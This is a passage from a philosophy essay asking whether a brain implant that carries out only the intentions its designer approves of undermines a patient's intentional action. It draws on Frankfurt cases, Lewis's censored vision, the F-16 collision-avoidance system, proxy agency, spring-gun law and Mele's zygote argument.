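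He answers that the neuroscientists guide the process towards an outcome they want, while the prosthesis has no intentions and is not an agent. Its designers gave it a role that healthy brain tissue would otherwise play in the system that is Plum, and it is functionally integrated into that system. He classes a computer that exercised the neuroscientists' kind of control with the neuroscientists. But if the neuroscientists had pledged always to help Plum achieve his goals, whatever they themselves wanted, he would class them with the prosthesis and say that they shared responsibility for the murder.

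These differences separate the prosthesis from a team of scheming neuroscientists. It is much less clear that they separate it from the fail-safe, which also has no intentions and is no more of an agent. So the prosthesis's lack of a mind can't explain why it is harmless.

The argument treats the fail-safe as a threat to agency because of its designer's intentions, but the prosthesis also had a designer with intentions. She wanted Plum to be able to make decisions again, and the implant carries out this wish in her absence. It therefore implements her intentions by proxy, as premise 3 says the fail-safe does. If premise 4 is true as it stands, she has taken over control of Plum's decisions, and Plum makes none. But Buckareff says that Plum does make them. Having a designer with intentions therefore can't be the whole difference between a device that undermines agency and one that preserves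 it.

Buckareff can't easily reply that the prosthesis's designer is too remote to count, since the fail-safe's designer may be just as remote. He also describes the prosthesis as creating a "heteromesial" path, which in Bishop's usage means a path that runs through a second agent's intentional action. No second agent does anything while Plum is making up his mind, so the description makes sense only if the people who made or implanted the prosthesis count as part of the path.

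The designers' remoteness raises a further problem. Buckareff confines his argument about Plum to Case 1 and says he is unsure how best to answer Case 2, in which the neuroscientists did all their work in advance. Other compatibilists also treat the two cases differently. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the intentional causation is confined to the beginning of his life, but not in Case 1. The surgeon who built the fail-safe had also finished his work before his patient intended anything. Her case resembles Case 1 because his device acts after she has formed her intention, but the prosthesis also acts at that stage, since it switches on when Plum intends to make up his mind.

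Functional integration might still distinguish the prosthesis from the fail-safe, but an engineer could integrate a fail-safe just as thoroughly. The device might sit in the patient's brain for thirty years and replace a damaged nerve that would otherwise have moved her hand. Buckareff would have to say that its *function* is still to serve the surgeon, whereas the prosthesis functions to serve Plum. This reply is natural and fits his remark about the neuroscientists' pledge. The designer of the prosthesis wanted Plum to reach a decision, whatever it might be, while the surgeon wanted a particular will signed.

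If this is the difference, premise 4 has to be narrowed to the claim that a designer takes over control when a device serves a result that *he* favours, and not when it serves whatever the agent intends. But the two devices also differ in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A prosthesis for the patient's hand would also have moved it to tear up the will if she had intended that, whereas the fail-safe carries out her intentions only when they match the surgeon's. An engineer could discover this by testing the implant, without knowing who built it or why.

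## Four ways a fail-safe device can act on a movement

An engineer who tests an implant in this way learns which intentions lead to which movements. She doesn't yet learn what the device did in between. A device that "intervenes" might do any of four things:

- *Standing by.* The device monitors the person's signals from outside the path they travel along. It acts only if she is about to stray from what its designer wants.
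- *Permitting.* The device works like a gate in the path, and either lets her own signal through or blocks it.
- *Executing.* The surgeon has cut her own path. The device detects her intention and, if the designer approves of it, produces the movement itself.
- *Correcting.* The device passes on commands that the designer approves of and replaces any other command with an approved one.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a woman may intend to raise her arm by 10, 20, 30 or 40 centimetres, and that the designer approves of 20 at most. When she intends more than that, a permitting or executing device leaves her arm where it is, while a correcting device raises it by 20. A device that stands by has to do *something* when it finally acts, so let it also hold the arm to 20. The arm then rises by these distances, in centimetres:

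| Operation | Intends 10 | Intends 20 | Intends 30 | Intends 40 | What the device contributes | Does the movement vary with the intention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing by | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Nothing up to 20; above that, it takes over | Up to 20, then fixed |
| Permitting | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | An open gate up to 20; above that, a closed one | Up to 20, then no movement |
| Executing | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | The whole movement up to 20; above that, nothing | Up to 20, then no movement |
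| Correcting | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Passes the command on up to 20; above that, replaces it | Up to 20, then fixed |

When she intends 20 centimetres, her arm rises by 20 with each of these devices. Over the whole range, permitting gives the same results as executing, and standing by gives the same results as correcting. Comparing her intentions with her movements therefore wouldn't show which device in a pair she has. For the same reason, the sensitivity condition, which requires the movement to vary with the intention, can't distinguish permitting from executing. If she raises her arm intentionally with one of them and not with the other, the difference must be due to how the movement came about.

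### Standing by

The best-known case of standing by comes from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will intervene only if he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else. He might then use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

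Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he had no alternative. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there.

In *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer 1982), Black is a "nefarious neurosurgeon" who leaves a mechanism in Jones's brain while removing a tumour, and a computer monitors Jones. If Jones shows signs of deciding to vote for Carter, the computer makes him decide to vote for Reagan and then do so. Jones decides on Reagan by himself, so the computer doesn't intervene. Fischer says that in such a case "you can be in charge without being in control". He adds that if the computer had intervened, it isn't clear that Jones would have been acting at all. The implant might therefore leave Jones's vote entirely his own unless the computer intervenes.

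*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* disputes Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility. It claims that stories like his persuade people only through a bad argument, and that nobody who starts out believing the principle should give it up because of them. But someone could hold that Jones isn't to blame for a vote he couldn't avoid and still agree that he voted intentionally.

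A very similar set-up in the philosophy of perception led to the opposite verdict. In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asks what seeing requires beyond a visual experience that matches the scene before one's eyes and is caused by it. The scene needn't cause the experience by the normal route. Lewis thinks a blind person could see with a prosthetic eye, which might consist of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain.

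But matching and causation aren't enough for seeing. Lewis imagines a blind man with electrodes in his brain that can give him the experience of only one sort of landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene is bright enough. By chance he is facing that sort of landscape on a bright day, so the scene causes an experience that matches it, but he doesn't see it. Lewis says this is because a different scene would not have given him a correspondingly different experience. This is the sensitivity condition applied to seeing, with the scene in place of the intention and the experience in place of the movement.

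The dependence can have gaps. A man who has to do business with Martians can't stand the sight of them, and a hypnotist has arranged for him to seem to see a nice black cat whenever a Martian is in front of him. Lewis says that the man sees perfectly well when no Martians are around.

In Lewis's hardest case, which takes this idea to an extreme, a censor stands ready to make sure that a person has one particular visual experience, whatever is in front of her. The scene in front of her happens to produce that experience through her healthy eyes, so the censor does nothing, but Lewis concludes that she still doesn't see.

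One might object that the censor did nothing, and that if it had also done nothing in front of another scene, she would have seen that scene too. Lewis replies that the censor's idleness is one of the causes of her experience. The censor would not have been idle if the scene had been different, so we can't hold its idleness fixed when we ask what would have happened then. The deciding point for Lewis is that she cannot tell one scene from another by sight, so the match between her experience and the scene is a lucky accident, as it was with the light meter.

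### Why the verdicts pull apart

Suppose the designer in the arm example approves only of a rise of exactly 20 centimetres. The standby device is then a censor for movements, because the woman's arm will rise by 20 centimetres whatever she intends. She intends 20, and her own nerves and muscles raise the arm while the device stays idle. If we apply Lewis's test to action, which he doesn't do himself, she hasn't raised her arm intentionally, because how far it rises doesn't depend on her intention. By Frankfurt's reasoning she has, because the device played no part in moving it.

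Frankfurt's reasoning concerns what brought the movement about, while Lewis's test concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* draws a similar distinction between productive and difference-making concepts of causation, and argues that the causal theory of perception needs the productive one. In ordinary life, an intention that produces a movement usually also makes a difference to it. When the censor is idle, however, the woman's intention produces the movement but makes no difference to how high her arm goes.

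Lewis's verdict may also be more tempting for seeing than for acting, because we use our eyes to find things out, whereas raising an arm doesn't have to give anyone information. An experience that would have been the same whatever was there is a poor way to find anything out.

Applied to action, Lewis's test has the odd consequence that whether someone acts can depend on the setting of an idle device. As long as the designer approves of any height up to 20 centimetres, the height of the woman's arm still depends on her intention over part of the range. She is like the man with the Martians, and she counts as raising her arm. Now suppose the designer changes the setting overnight to exactly 20. In the morning she again intends 20, and her arm again rises by 20 without any help. The same things happen in her brain and arm, and the device is still idle, but the test implies that she no longer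 acts. It is much more plausible that she raised her arm on both days and that the new setting only took away her alternatives.

The same difficulty arises if we apply the sensitivity condition to the person and the device together. We need a version whose result an idle device can't change.

### Testing only the mechanism at work

One such version appeared two years after Lewis's paper, when Lewis corrected himself under the pseudonym Bruce Le Catt. *Censored Vision* (Le Catt 1982) maintains that the person with the idle censor clearly sees, and complains that Lewis "stubbornly insists" on the wrong verdict.

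Le Catt proposes to look at the steps of the process that actually took place. In the arm example, with the designer approving of exactly 20 centimetres, there is a point on the nerve where the device checks the signal and a later point where it could interfere. Between the two, the signal is already past the check but hasn't yet reached the place where the device could stop it. Two things are then true:

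1. If the woman had intended 30, the signal between the two points would have been a signal for 30.
2. If the signal between the two points had been one for 30, her arm would have risen by 30.

It doesn't follow that her arm would have risen by 30 if she had intended 30, and in fact it wouldn't have, because the device would have detected the different signal in time. The second statement is true because it concerns a signal that changes only after the check. We must imagine that everything up to then happened as it really did, so the device has found a signal for 20 and stayed idle. Le Catt adopts Lewis's rule that when we ask what an event would have caused, we shouldn't reason backwards to a different past that might have led to it. The movement therefore depends on the signal and the signal depends on the intention, but the movement doesn't depend on the intention. Le Catt calls this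 stepwise dependence and counts it as enough for seeing. It is missing in the case of the light meter, where the details of the scene are lost as soon as the meter has measured the brightness.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a related fix to the theory of moral responsibility. They identify the mechanism that actually led to the action, such as Jones's ordinary deliberation, and ask what that kind of mechanism would do if there were good reasons to act differently. The agent has the control that responsibility requires if the mechanism is his own and responds well enough to such reasons. Jones's deliberation may pass this test because it might have led him to choose Carter if he had learned something dreadful about Reagan, even though the computer would never have let him vote for Carter.

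The same method applies to the woman's arm. We leave out the idle device and test the nerves and muscles that actually raised the arm. They would have raised it by 10, 30 or 40 centimetres if she had intended that, so they are fully sensitive to her intentions.

This repair requires us to say what belongs to the mechanism, and Lewis could ask why we may leave out the censor when its idleness was one of the causes. Le Catt answers that the censor must be separate from the working mechanism, with an interval between the check and any interference. The censor may be a person, an artifact that serves its maker's purpose, or something that censors by pure accident. But he concedes that if someone integrated the censor into the working mechanism, it would no longer be clear that the person sees.

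Looking only at the mechanism at work also helps with devices that interfere at random. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (Fischer 2012), Black tosses a coin just before Jones decides how to vote. If it lands tails, Black will make Jones vote for the candidate Jones doesn't want. It lands heads, so Black leaves him alone and Jones votes as he meant to. Over many repetitions Jones would succeed only about half the time, so his success looks unreliable on a reliability account that counts the tosses as part of the process. But his deliberation and vote are exactly what they would have been without the coin, so it is hard to deny that the vote was his.

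An idle device can still affect what a person is to blame for *not* doing. Fischer discusses a man who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He doesn't seem responsible for failing to save the child, although the sharks never did anything. Similarly, suppose the woman could warn a friend only by raising her arm 40 centimetres, and she doesn't care enough to try. The device would have stopped her at 20. We can blame her for not trying, but perhaps not for failing to warn her friend.

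### Permitting

A gate is in the path, so we can't leave it out as we did the idle device. When the woman intends to raise her arm by 20 centimetres, her arm won't move unless the gate opens. But once it is open, her own signal reaches her muscles and determines how far and how fast the arm rises. The gate contributes to the movement roughly as an unlocked door contributes to someone walking into a room. If it stays open while the arm is moving, she can slow down or change her mind, so she also has guidance.

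When she intends 30, the gate closes and her arm stays down. The device has prevented an action, but it hasn't stopped a movement from being hers, because there is no movement to attribute to her or to the designer. There is no causal deviance either, because deviance requires the intended result to occur. She may have a serious complaint against the designer for preventing her from acting, but not for moving her arm without her.

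### Executing

With an executing device, her arm moves just as she intended, but it is still an open question whether she moved it. The movement meets the immediacy condition, as it would with any device that has no mental states. Within the approved range, her arm goes as high as she intends. Whether she guides it depends on when the device reads her intentions. If the device reads her intention once and then carries out the whole movement, she cannot stop halfway. If it keeps reading her intentions while the arm is rising, she can stop or lower it much as she could with a healthy arm.

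Lewis suggests an analogy with eyes. He admits that a prosthetic eye seems more convincing if none of its parts are agents that choose to cooperate, and if its computer is implanted rather than carried in a knapsack. But he suspects that these preferences only reflect a wish for the device to resemble a natural eye, and he sees no real need to limit how it might work. If we are as generous about arms, an executing device that carried out *all* of the woman's intentions would be a prosthesis.

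The device in the illustration, however, carries out only the movements the designer approves of. With an idle device, we could set the designer's preferences aside because they had no effect on the mechanism that moved her arm. Here the device is part of that mechanism. If we test the mechanism on its own, as Fischer and Ravizza's method requires, it still raises the arm by 10 or 20 centimetres and does nothing for 30 or 40.

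A limited range can't by itself stop a movement from being intentional. A stiff shoulder may keep someone from raising her arm above a certain height, but she still raises it intentionally below that height. The case gets harder as the range shrinks. If the device responds only to an intention to raise the arm by exactly 20 centimetres, the woman can't vary the height, but she can still determine whether and when the arm rises. A person whose interface offers a single command, such as ringing a bell, is in the same position, and it seems wrong to say that she never rings the bell.

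### Correcting

If she intends to raise her arm 30 centimetres and the device makes it rise 20, she doesn't intentionally raise it 20 centimetres. She may still intentionally raise her arm, because on Davidson's view an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

Whether a person is still raising her arm when a device corrects the movement depends on how the device does it. Some cars have a speed limiter that caps the engine's power when the driver presses the pedal too hard. The driver still drives the car to work, though she doesn't choose to do 120 kilometres an hour rather than 140. An arm with a similar limiter would rise because of the person's own signal, and would come down again when she wanted it to. If the device instead replaces her signal with a complete stored movement that she can't stop, it is far less plausible that she is raising the arm at all.

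### A device that takes over an aircraft

In 2014 the United States Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It acts only when a crash is imminent and the pilot has not pulled up by the time pilots normally would. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls the nose up at about 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time with a switch on the control stick. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and eleven pilots.

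In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. As it dived, his instructor radioed him to recover. The system began to pull up at roughly 8,700 feet. During the manoeuvre the student regained consciousness and pulled back on the stick himself.

This system stands by for nearly all of a flight while the pilot flies as if it weren't there, but when it acts, it takes over control of the aircraft. The student was unconscious and intended nothing when his recovery began, so the start of it was not his action. Once he pulled on the stick, he was helping to raise the nose.

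Suppose instead that a conscious pilot intends to pull up, but the system does so an instant before his hand moves. The aircraft does what he intended, but his intention didn't cause the climb, because the system responds only to the terrain. So this isn't causal deviance either. If the pilot then notices the manoeuvre, is content with it and keeps a finger near the override switch, he resembles Frankfurt's driver, who lets his car coast downhill and is ready to brake. One could then argue that the rest of the climb is under the pilot's guidance, provided that he has enough time to use the switch.

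### Which operation Buckareff has in mind

Buckareff describes a fail-safe that intervenes to "execute the intentions of the first agent when they align" with the designer's. This wording fits more than one of the four operations.

Buckareff's device acts when the patient's intention aligns with the surgeon's, although the word "fail-safe" suggests a device that stands by. The computer used by Fischer's neurosurgeon, Black, does stand by when Jones's inclination suits Black, and acts only when it doesn't. If Buckareff's device worked that way, the elderly patient who wants to sign the surgeon's preferred will would sign it herself, without the device intervening. Buckareff's argument wouldn't apply to her, because it is about devices that intervene.

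"Execute when they align" could also mean that the device permits the movement. It would then check the patient's intention and let her own signal through to her hand. The device would still intervene in a sense, but the movement would remain under her control, so Buckareff's verdict that she doesn't act intentionally would be hard to defend.

Correcting applies when the intentions don't align, and Buckareff doesn't say what his device does then. If the patient meant to leave everything to her nephew but her hand wrote something else, she didn't write that intentionally, and we don't need a theory of causal deviance to explain why.

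The remaining way is executing, which fits his wording best and gives his verdict the best chance of being right. The device moves the patient's hand in place of her own path, which would have worked. But if the device follows her intention closely and lets her stop in the middle of her signature, it differs from a prosthesis mainly in that it wouldn't have carried out an intention the surgeon disliked. The surgeon's preferences are now built into the mechanism that moves her hand, and Le Catt expected no clear verdict about arrangements of this kind.

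## Whether the designer's intention makes the difference

An executing device with the surgeon's preferences built into it responds to some of the patient's intentions but not to others. The same pattern of responses could have a different source, or no designer at all. We can test whether the surgeon's intention itself matters by keeping the device the same and changing only its origin.

### One device with five origins

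An implant has replaced the elderly patient's own path from brain to hand. It carries out her intention to sign any document except a will that benefits her nephew. It follows the strokes she intends, and it stops if she changes her mind. Nobody can adjust it from outside. Today, for reasons of her own, she intends to sign a will that leaves everything to a hospital, and her hand signs it. The implant might have come about in any of these ways:

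- *Malice.* A surgeon with a grudge against the nephew built it to keep the money from him.
- *Benevolence.* A surgeon who fears that the nephew would drink himself to death built it for the nephew's sake, without asking the patient.
- *A lapsed intention.* The surgeon with the grudge has since died, or has forgiven the nephew but can no longer reach the implant.
- *Misuse.* An engineer designed it for people who want protection from a grasping relative, and meant them to have it only at their own request. A crooked lawyer stole one and had it put into the patient without her knowledge.
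- *Chance.* Nobody built it. After an injury, scar tissue happened to grow into a structure that does exactly the same thing.

Whether the patient signs the will intentionally depends on which of three views is right. On Buckareff's *proxy view*, she doesn't if the device is carrying out another agent's intention. What I will call the *ownership view* starts from Stout's (2007) claim, in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, that in cases with two agents the agency belongs to whoever "embodies" the goal-directed mechanism that produces the behaviour. One can develop this by asking whose goal the mechanism serves and who can redirect it. On the *link view*, she acts if her movement reliably matches her intention and depends on it, whatever the link's origin.

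| Origin | Proxy view | Ownership view | Link view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | She doesn't sign intentionally | Unclear: it serves the surgeon's goal, but only she can redirect it | She signs |
| Benevolence | She doesn't sign intentionally | Unclear, for the same reason | She signs |
| Lapsed intention | Unclear | She signs | She signs |
| Misuse | She signs, unless the lawyer's intention counts | Unclear: it serves the lawyer's goal, but only she can redirect it | She signs |
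| Chance | She signs | She signs | She signs |

On all of these views, the designer's good intentions make no difference, so the verdict is the same for a kind surgeon who wants one particular result as for a spiteful one.

### The proxy view

The surgeon could have hired an assistant instead of building a device. The assistant would read the patient's intentions and, when he found one that the surgeon would approve of, decide to stimulate the nerves to her hand. This case is much like Peacocke's neurophysiologist, and most philosophers would deny that the patient is acting. It would be surprising if replacing the assistant with a program that follows the same instructions gave the patient back her agency. This is probably the best argument for the proxy view, although Buckareff doesn't make it.

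But the device differs from the assistant it replaced, who could have disobeyed and who decided each time whether the patient's hand would move. If those decisions were what kept her from acting, the device removes that obstacle. The surgeon's decision to build the device is a poor substitute for them, because he made it before she had formed any intention to sign.

The proxy view also has trouble with lapsed intentions. Suppose the surgeon forgives the nephew five minutes before the patient signs. If the device has to carry out an intention that somebody still has, then she has regained her agency through a change of heart that made no difference to her, the implant or her hand. If the surgeon's former intention is enough, then he controls her hand for a purpose he no longer has. That is perhaps less absurd, since people carry out the wishes of the dead, but an executor knows those wishes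 and decides to follow them, whereas the implant just keeps working.

The stolen implant raises a simpler problem. Its designer wanted people to have it only at their own request, so it isn't carrying out her intentions when it moves this patient's hand. Buckareff could say that the lawyer's intention counts instead. This is sensible, but it means that the purpose somebody is using the device for matters, rather than why anyone designed it.

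Finally, the proxy view implies that a patient with the scar tissue signs her will and a patient with the surgeon's implant doesn't, although no test on either of them would reveal a difference. A defender could answer that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery may also differ only in their origin. Some facts depend on history, and Enç thought deviance was among them. But we have a reason to care where banknotes come from, since money would be worthless if anyone could print it. Our reason to care who built the implant seems to concern the surgeon's conduct. If he built it, he interfered with a patient's body for a private end, and perhaps a court should look at the will. We can accept both points without denying that she signed it.

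### The ownership view

Stout thinks of action as the working of a mechanism and rejects the picture of it as a chain of events with a mental state somewhere in the middle. In his example, the wind dries the washing if the washing becomes dry through a drying mechanism that the wind embodies. If the wind instead blows open a window, which bangs into the button of a tumble dryer with the washing inside, the wind has caused the washing to be dry but hasn't dried it, because the mechanism was the dryer's.

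In intentional action, the mechanism characteristically produces whatever should happen for the agent to reach a goal, by the standard of some version of practical reasoning, which may be flawed. For example, a woman posting a letter walks to the postbox because that is how to get it posted, and if the postbox were somewhere else, she would walk there instead.

Stout then considers an example of Robert Audi's. Tom intends to look at his watch to cut short a conversation. Ann, who likes to think she is making people do things they would do anyway, presses her buttons, and Tom looks at his watch when and how he meant to. According to Stout, Tom isn't intentionally looking at his watch, because the goal-directed mechanism at work is Ann's, even though Tom's body is part of it. Stout admits that he hasn't explained what it is to "embody" a mechanism, and calls this a challenge to his account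 rather than an objection.

Asking the two questions about goals and redirection is one way to meet the challenge. In Tom's case, both answers point to Ann, because she is pursuing a goal of her own and could have made him scratch his ear instead.

Buckareff quotes Stout in support of his verdict on Plum, whose neuroscientists are also at their controls. The quotation probably doesn't help him with the fail-safe. If the patient's pen runs dry, she picks up another, and if the witness points to a different line, she signs there. These adjustments serve her goal, and the implant makes none on the surgeon's behalf. If she gave up on wills and wrote her nephew a large cheque, the implant would move her hand to sign it, even though this would ruin the surgeon's plan. So by Stout's definition, the mechanism that fits means to ends while she signs seems to be hers.

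The surgeon might answer that he fitted means to ends earlier, when he designed the implant, just as someone who posts a letter has done his part in getting it delivered. That is true, but the postman also acts when he delivers the letter. Likewise, the patient's signature could be both her own action and a step in the surgeon's plan.

When the implant serves the surgeon's goal but only the patient can redirect it, the ownership view's two tests conflict, and only one can decide the case. Serving someone else's goal can't be enough to remove her agency, because a secretary who types her employer's letters still types them intentionally. The power to redirect the device looks more relevant, but only if the surgeon uses it. If he had kept a remote control in a drawer and never touched it, the patient would have signed exactly as she did, so his unused power can't have stopped her from acting,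 any more than Black stopped Jones in Frankfurt's example by being ready to intervene. But if the test is whether someone uses the remote control, the ownership view no longer depends on the implant's origin, because a passer-by who found the remote control and steered her hand with it would pre-empt her just as the surgeon would.

Ownership can also change while the device stays the same. Stout compares his account with Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which says that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for how it works. Suppose the patient discovers the spiteful surgeon's implant on Monday and decides to keep it, because she has always given in to her nephew and is glad of the help. The implant now serves her goal as well as the surgeon's. This may well affect how responsible she is for what she signs on Tuesday. It is harder to believe that she signed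 nothing intentionally on Sunday, when the implant moved her hand in the same way.

### The link view

The link view treats the patient with the surgeon's implant and the patient with the scar tissue alike, because every step from the intention to the ink on the page is the same. Le Catt was just as indifferent to where the idle censor of vision came from. A philosopher who holds the link view can still say that origins matter for other purposes. They explain why the implant does not respond to some of the patient's intentions, and they determine whether she can blame someone for it.

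Tom and Ann are a harder case for this view. If Ann always matches people's intentions, the link between Tom's intention and his movement is as dependable as the implant. The link view then implies that Tom looks at his watch intentionally, contrary to what Audi, Stout and most other philosophers would say. One could accept this, as one could accept that the neurophysiologist's patient acts, or one could add that a movement is intentional only if nobody else chooses it between the intention and its fulfilment. This addition isn't arbitrary, because Ann's choice is one of the events in the link, and Tom's movement depends on it. The surgeon made his choice before his patient intended anything, and it now affects her only through the implant, which we have held fixed.

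With this addition, the link view has an awkward borderline case. Suppose the surgeon detects the patient's intention to sign, switches on the implant so that it will carry out her intention, and dies a second later. His choice falls within the link, as Ann's did. If he had switched it on two seconds earlier, before the patient had made up her mind, his choice would have fallen outside the link. Letting her agency depend on those two seconds is uncomfortable. But the surgeon who waits is responding to her intention and deciding what will become of it, whereas the surgeon who acts early only determines what her body will be able to do. Letting her agency depend on this difference seems less objectionable than letting it depend on whether someone in another city changes their mind.

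### A machine that nobody built

Pereboom introduced a case in which a spontaneously generated machine, with no intelligent designer, does to Professor Plum what neuroscientists do to him in the original cases. He claims that Plum still wouldn't be responsible for the murder. If so, the involvement of other agents can't be what excuses Plum in those cases. This leaves room for Pereboom's own explanation, that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

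The example is about responsibility, and Pereboom thinks that Plum acts in all of these cases. But it causes a problem for anyone who thinks the neuroscientists' intentions prevent Plum from acting in Case 1. If the machine strengthens the same desires at the same moment, Plum will deliberate exactly as he did when the neuroscientists pressed the button. Yet the proxy view implies that he makes a decision only when the machine is responsible for the change.

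Buckareff mentions the machine when he sets out Pereboom's argument but doesn't return to it, and his other remarks conflict. He classes "any functionally equivalent computer" with the neuroscientists, which suggests that a chance machine would undermine Plum's agency too. But he also holds that only the exercise of the *neuroscientists'* powers undermines it in Case 1, so the machine should leave Plum's agency intact. He could hold that only the computer's function matters or that only an agent's involvement does, but the first option would require him to give up the appeal to the designer.

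Other critics of Pereboom can accept what he says about the machine. Alfred Mele argued in 2005 that determinism isn't what excuses Plum. Plum would still seem not responsible if the manipulation left some chance of a different outcome, so a manipulated man may have an excuse that an ordinary man in a deterministic world lacks. This reply doesn't require a manipulator with intentions, because a spontaneous machine could interfere in the same way. But its defenders still have to explain what is wrong with the interference.

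Demetriou's answer is that Plum's own states no longer cause one another. This answer doesn't require a designer either, because a machine that formed spontaneously could break those connections as easily as a team of neuroscientists could.

Another answer is that the influence bypasses Plum's own capacities to reflect on and change his attitudes. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses a case from Xiaofei Liu that tests this idea. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals act directly on his sensory organs and shape his character and way of reasoning. If bypassing is what excuses people, it should excuse this Plum too.

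None of these answers implies that the patient with the implant fails to act. She decided about the will by her own reasoning, so nothing bypassed that reasoning. The implant bypasses the damaged part of her motor system, but every prosthesis does that too.

### Whether a device can be a proxy

Buckareff says that the fail-safe implements its designer's intentions "by proxy", a term that normally applies to people. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one person's action can count as another person doing something. For example, a company announces a layoff when its spokeswoman reads out a statement, because the company has authorised her to deliver it and the audience recognises that she is speaking in that role. She also has to accept the role and use her own agency in carrying it out.

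The implant meets none of these conditions. It can't accept a role, and nobody who witnesses the will takes the signature to be the surgeon's. Proxy agency in this sense also presupposes an act that both parties contribute to, and the surgeon and his implant don't do anything collectively. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) treats proxy actions as intentional collective acts and gives the example of a jury delivering its verdict through a foreperson.

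Buckareff could reply that he meant something looser, like the control a man has through his thermostat. But even real proxies carry out less of their principal's intention than Buckareff's argument needs. Ludwig considers a man who gives someone a power of attorney over his investments and leaves the choices to her. Her purchases count as his, and he is intentionally handling his investments through her. But he doesn't intentionally buy the particular shares she chooses, because his intention covers the general task and her intention settles the details.

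The surgeon's intention is general in much the same way. He intended that the patient should never sign a will in the nephew's favour. He didn't intend this particular signature, and he may never have heard of the hospital. In Pears's terms, the specific intention to sign this will is the patient's. So if the implant carries out anyone's intention to leave money to the hospital, it carries out hers, while it carries out the surgeon's intention mainly when it doesn't move her hand.

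This reply is weaker if the surgeon's intention is more specific. He might have built a device that works only for one will, which he drafted himself. He would then have intended her to sign that particular document, though she would still determine whether and when she signed it.

Buckareff could appeal to another of Ludwig's cases, but it differs from the patient's in who makes the decision. A court-appointed guardian manages a child's property in the child's name, but we don't say that the child buys or sells anything, because the child hasn't authorised the guardian. One could argue that the patient likewise doesn't sign the will, because the implant signs in her name without her authority. But the guardian decides what to sell, and the child may know nothing about it, whereas the patient has read the will and decided to sign it. The implant adds no decision, so she doesn't have to authorise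 it, just as she doesn't have to authorise the nerves in her arm before writing with them.

### Spring guns and intervening acts

Courts have long dealt with people who leave a device to carry out their wishes. A spring gun is a firearm set off by a tripwire or an opening door. In *Bird v Holbrook* (England, 1828), a man had set one in his walled garden to protect his tulips. It shot a youth who had climbed in after a stray peahen, and the court held the man liable. In *Katko v Briney* (Supreme Court of Iowa, 1971), a couple had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse. It badly injured the leg of a man who came to steal old bottles and jars. The court upheld damages against the couple, on the principle that owners may not do with a mechanical device what they have no right to do in person.

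This seems to favour the proxy view, since the law treats the absent owner much as if he had fired the gun himself. A general intention can also be enough for liability, since the Brineys set the gun for whoever opened the door, without knowing who that would be. But the cases are about what the *owner* did. Nobody concluded that the burglar hadn't opened the bedroom door intentionally, although the gun's designers and owners had planned for someone to do just that. So we can hold the surgeon responsible for everything his implant does, and whether the patient signed is still a separate question.

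H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a free, deliberate and informed human act comes between an earlier act and the harm, we don't normally regard the earlier act as the cause. Suppose a man drops a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. He has still caused the forest fire if a breeze fans the flames, but if the flames are dying down and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it. A spring gun's firing, like the breeze, is not a human act, so the person who set the gun has still caused the injury.

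In the case of the will, though, the patient's decision to sign comes between the surgeon's work and the signature. Buckareff grants that she forms her intention on her own and for reasons. If we apply Hart and Honoré's principle to that decision, the signature traces back to her, and the surgeon has only given her a hand with a limited range. The analogy is imperfect because their principle concerns actions, and it is disputed whether she acts when her hand moves. But it still counts against treating the signature as the surgeon's doing alone.

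*Deviant Causation and the Law* (Bernstein 2018) describes a case that lets us vary the origin of a device when the deviance comes after the action. Assassin A shoots at a victim and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, sent by a different agency, who shoots the victim dead. Bernstein thinks that A has only attempted murder, but worries that legal definitions count A's act as murder, because A intended the death and took a substantial step towards it, and the victim wouldn't have died without A's shot. Hart and Honoré could reply that B's deliberate act breaks the causal connection between A's shot and the death.

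If Assassin B instead sets a spring gun before leaving town, and the vibration from A's shot triggers it, no deliberate act comes between A's shot and the death. Yet it still seems wrong to say that A killed the victim intentionally, because the death was a fluke. It would be just as much of a fluke if nobody had set the gun and it had fallen off a shelf. B's plan makes no difference to whether A killed intentionally, though it matters a great deal to whether B is a murderer.

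### A plan made thirty years earlier

In Mele's zygote argument, the designer finishes her work even before the agent exists. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. From her knowledge of the laws of nature and the present state of the universe, she works out that a zygote of a particular kind will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She assembles the zygote atom by atom in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates rationally and does what Diana planned. The argument has two premises:

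1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.

It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for anything.

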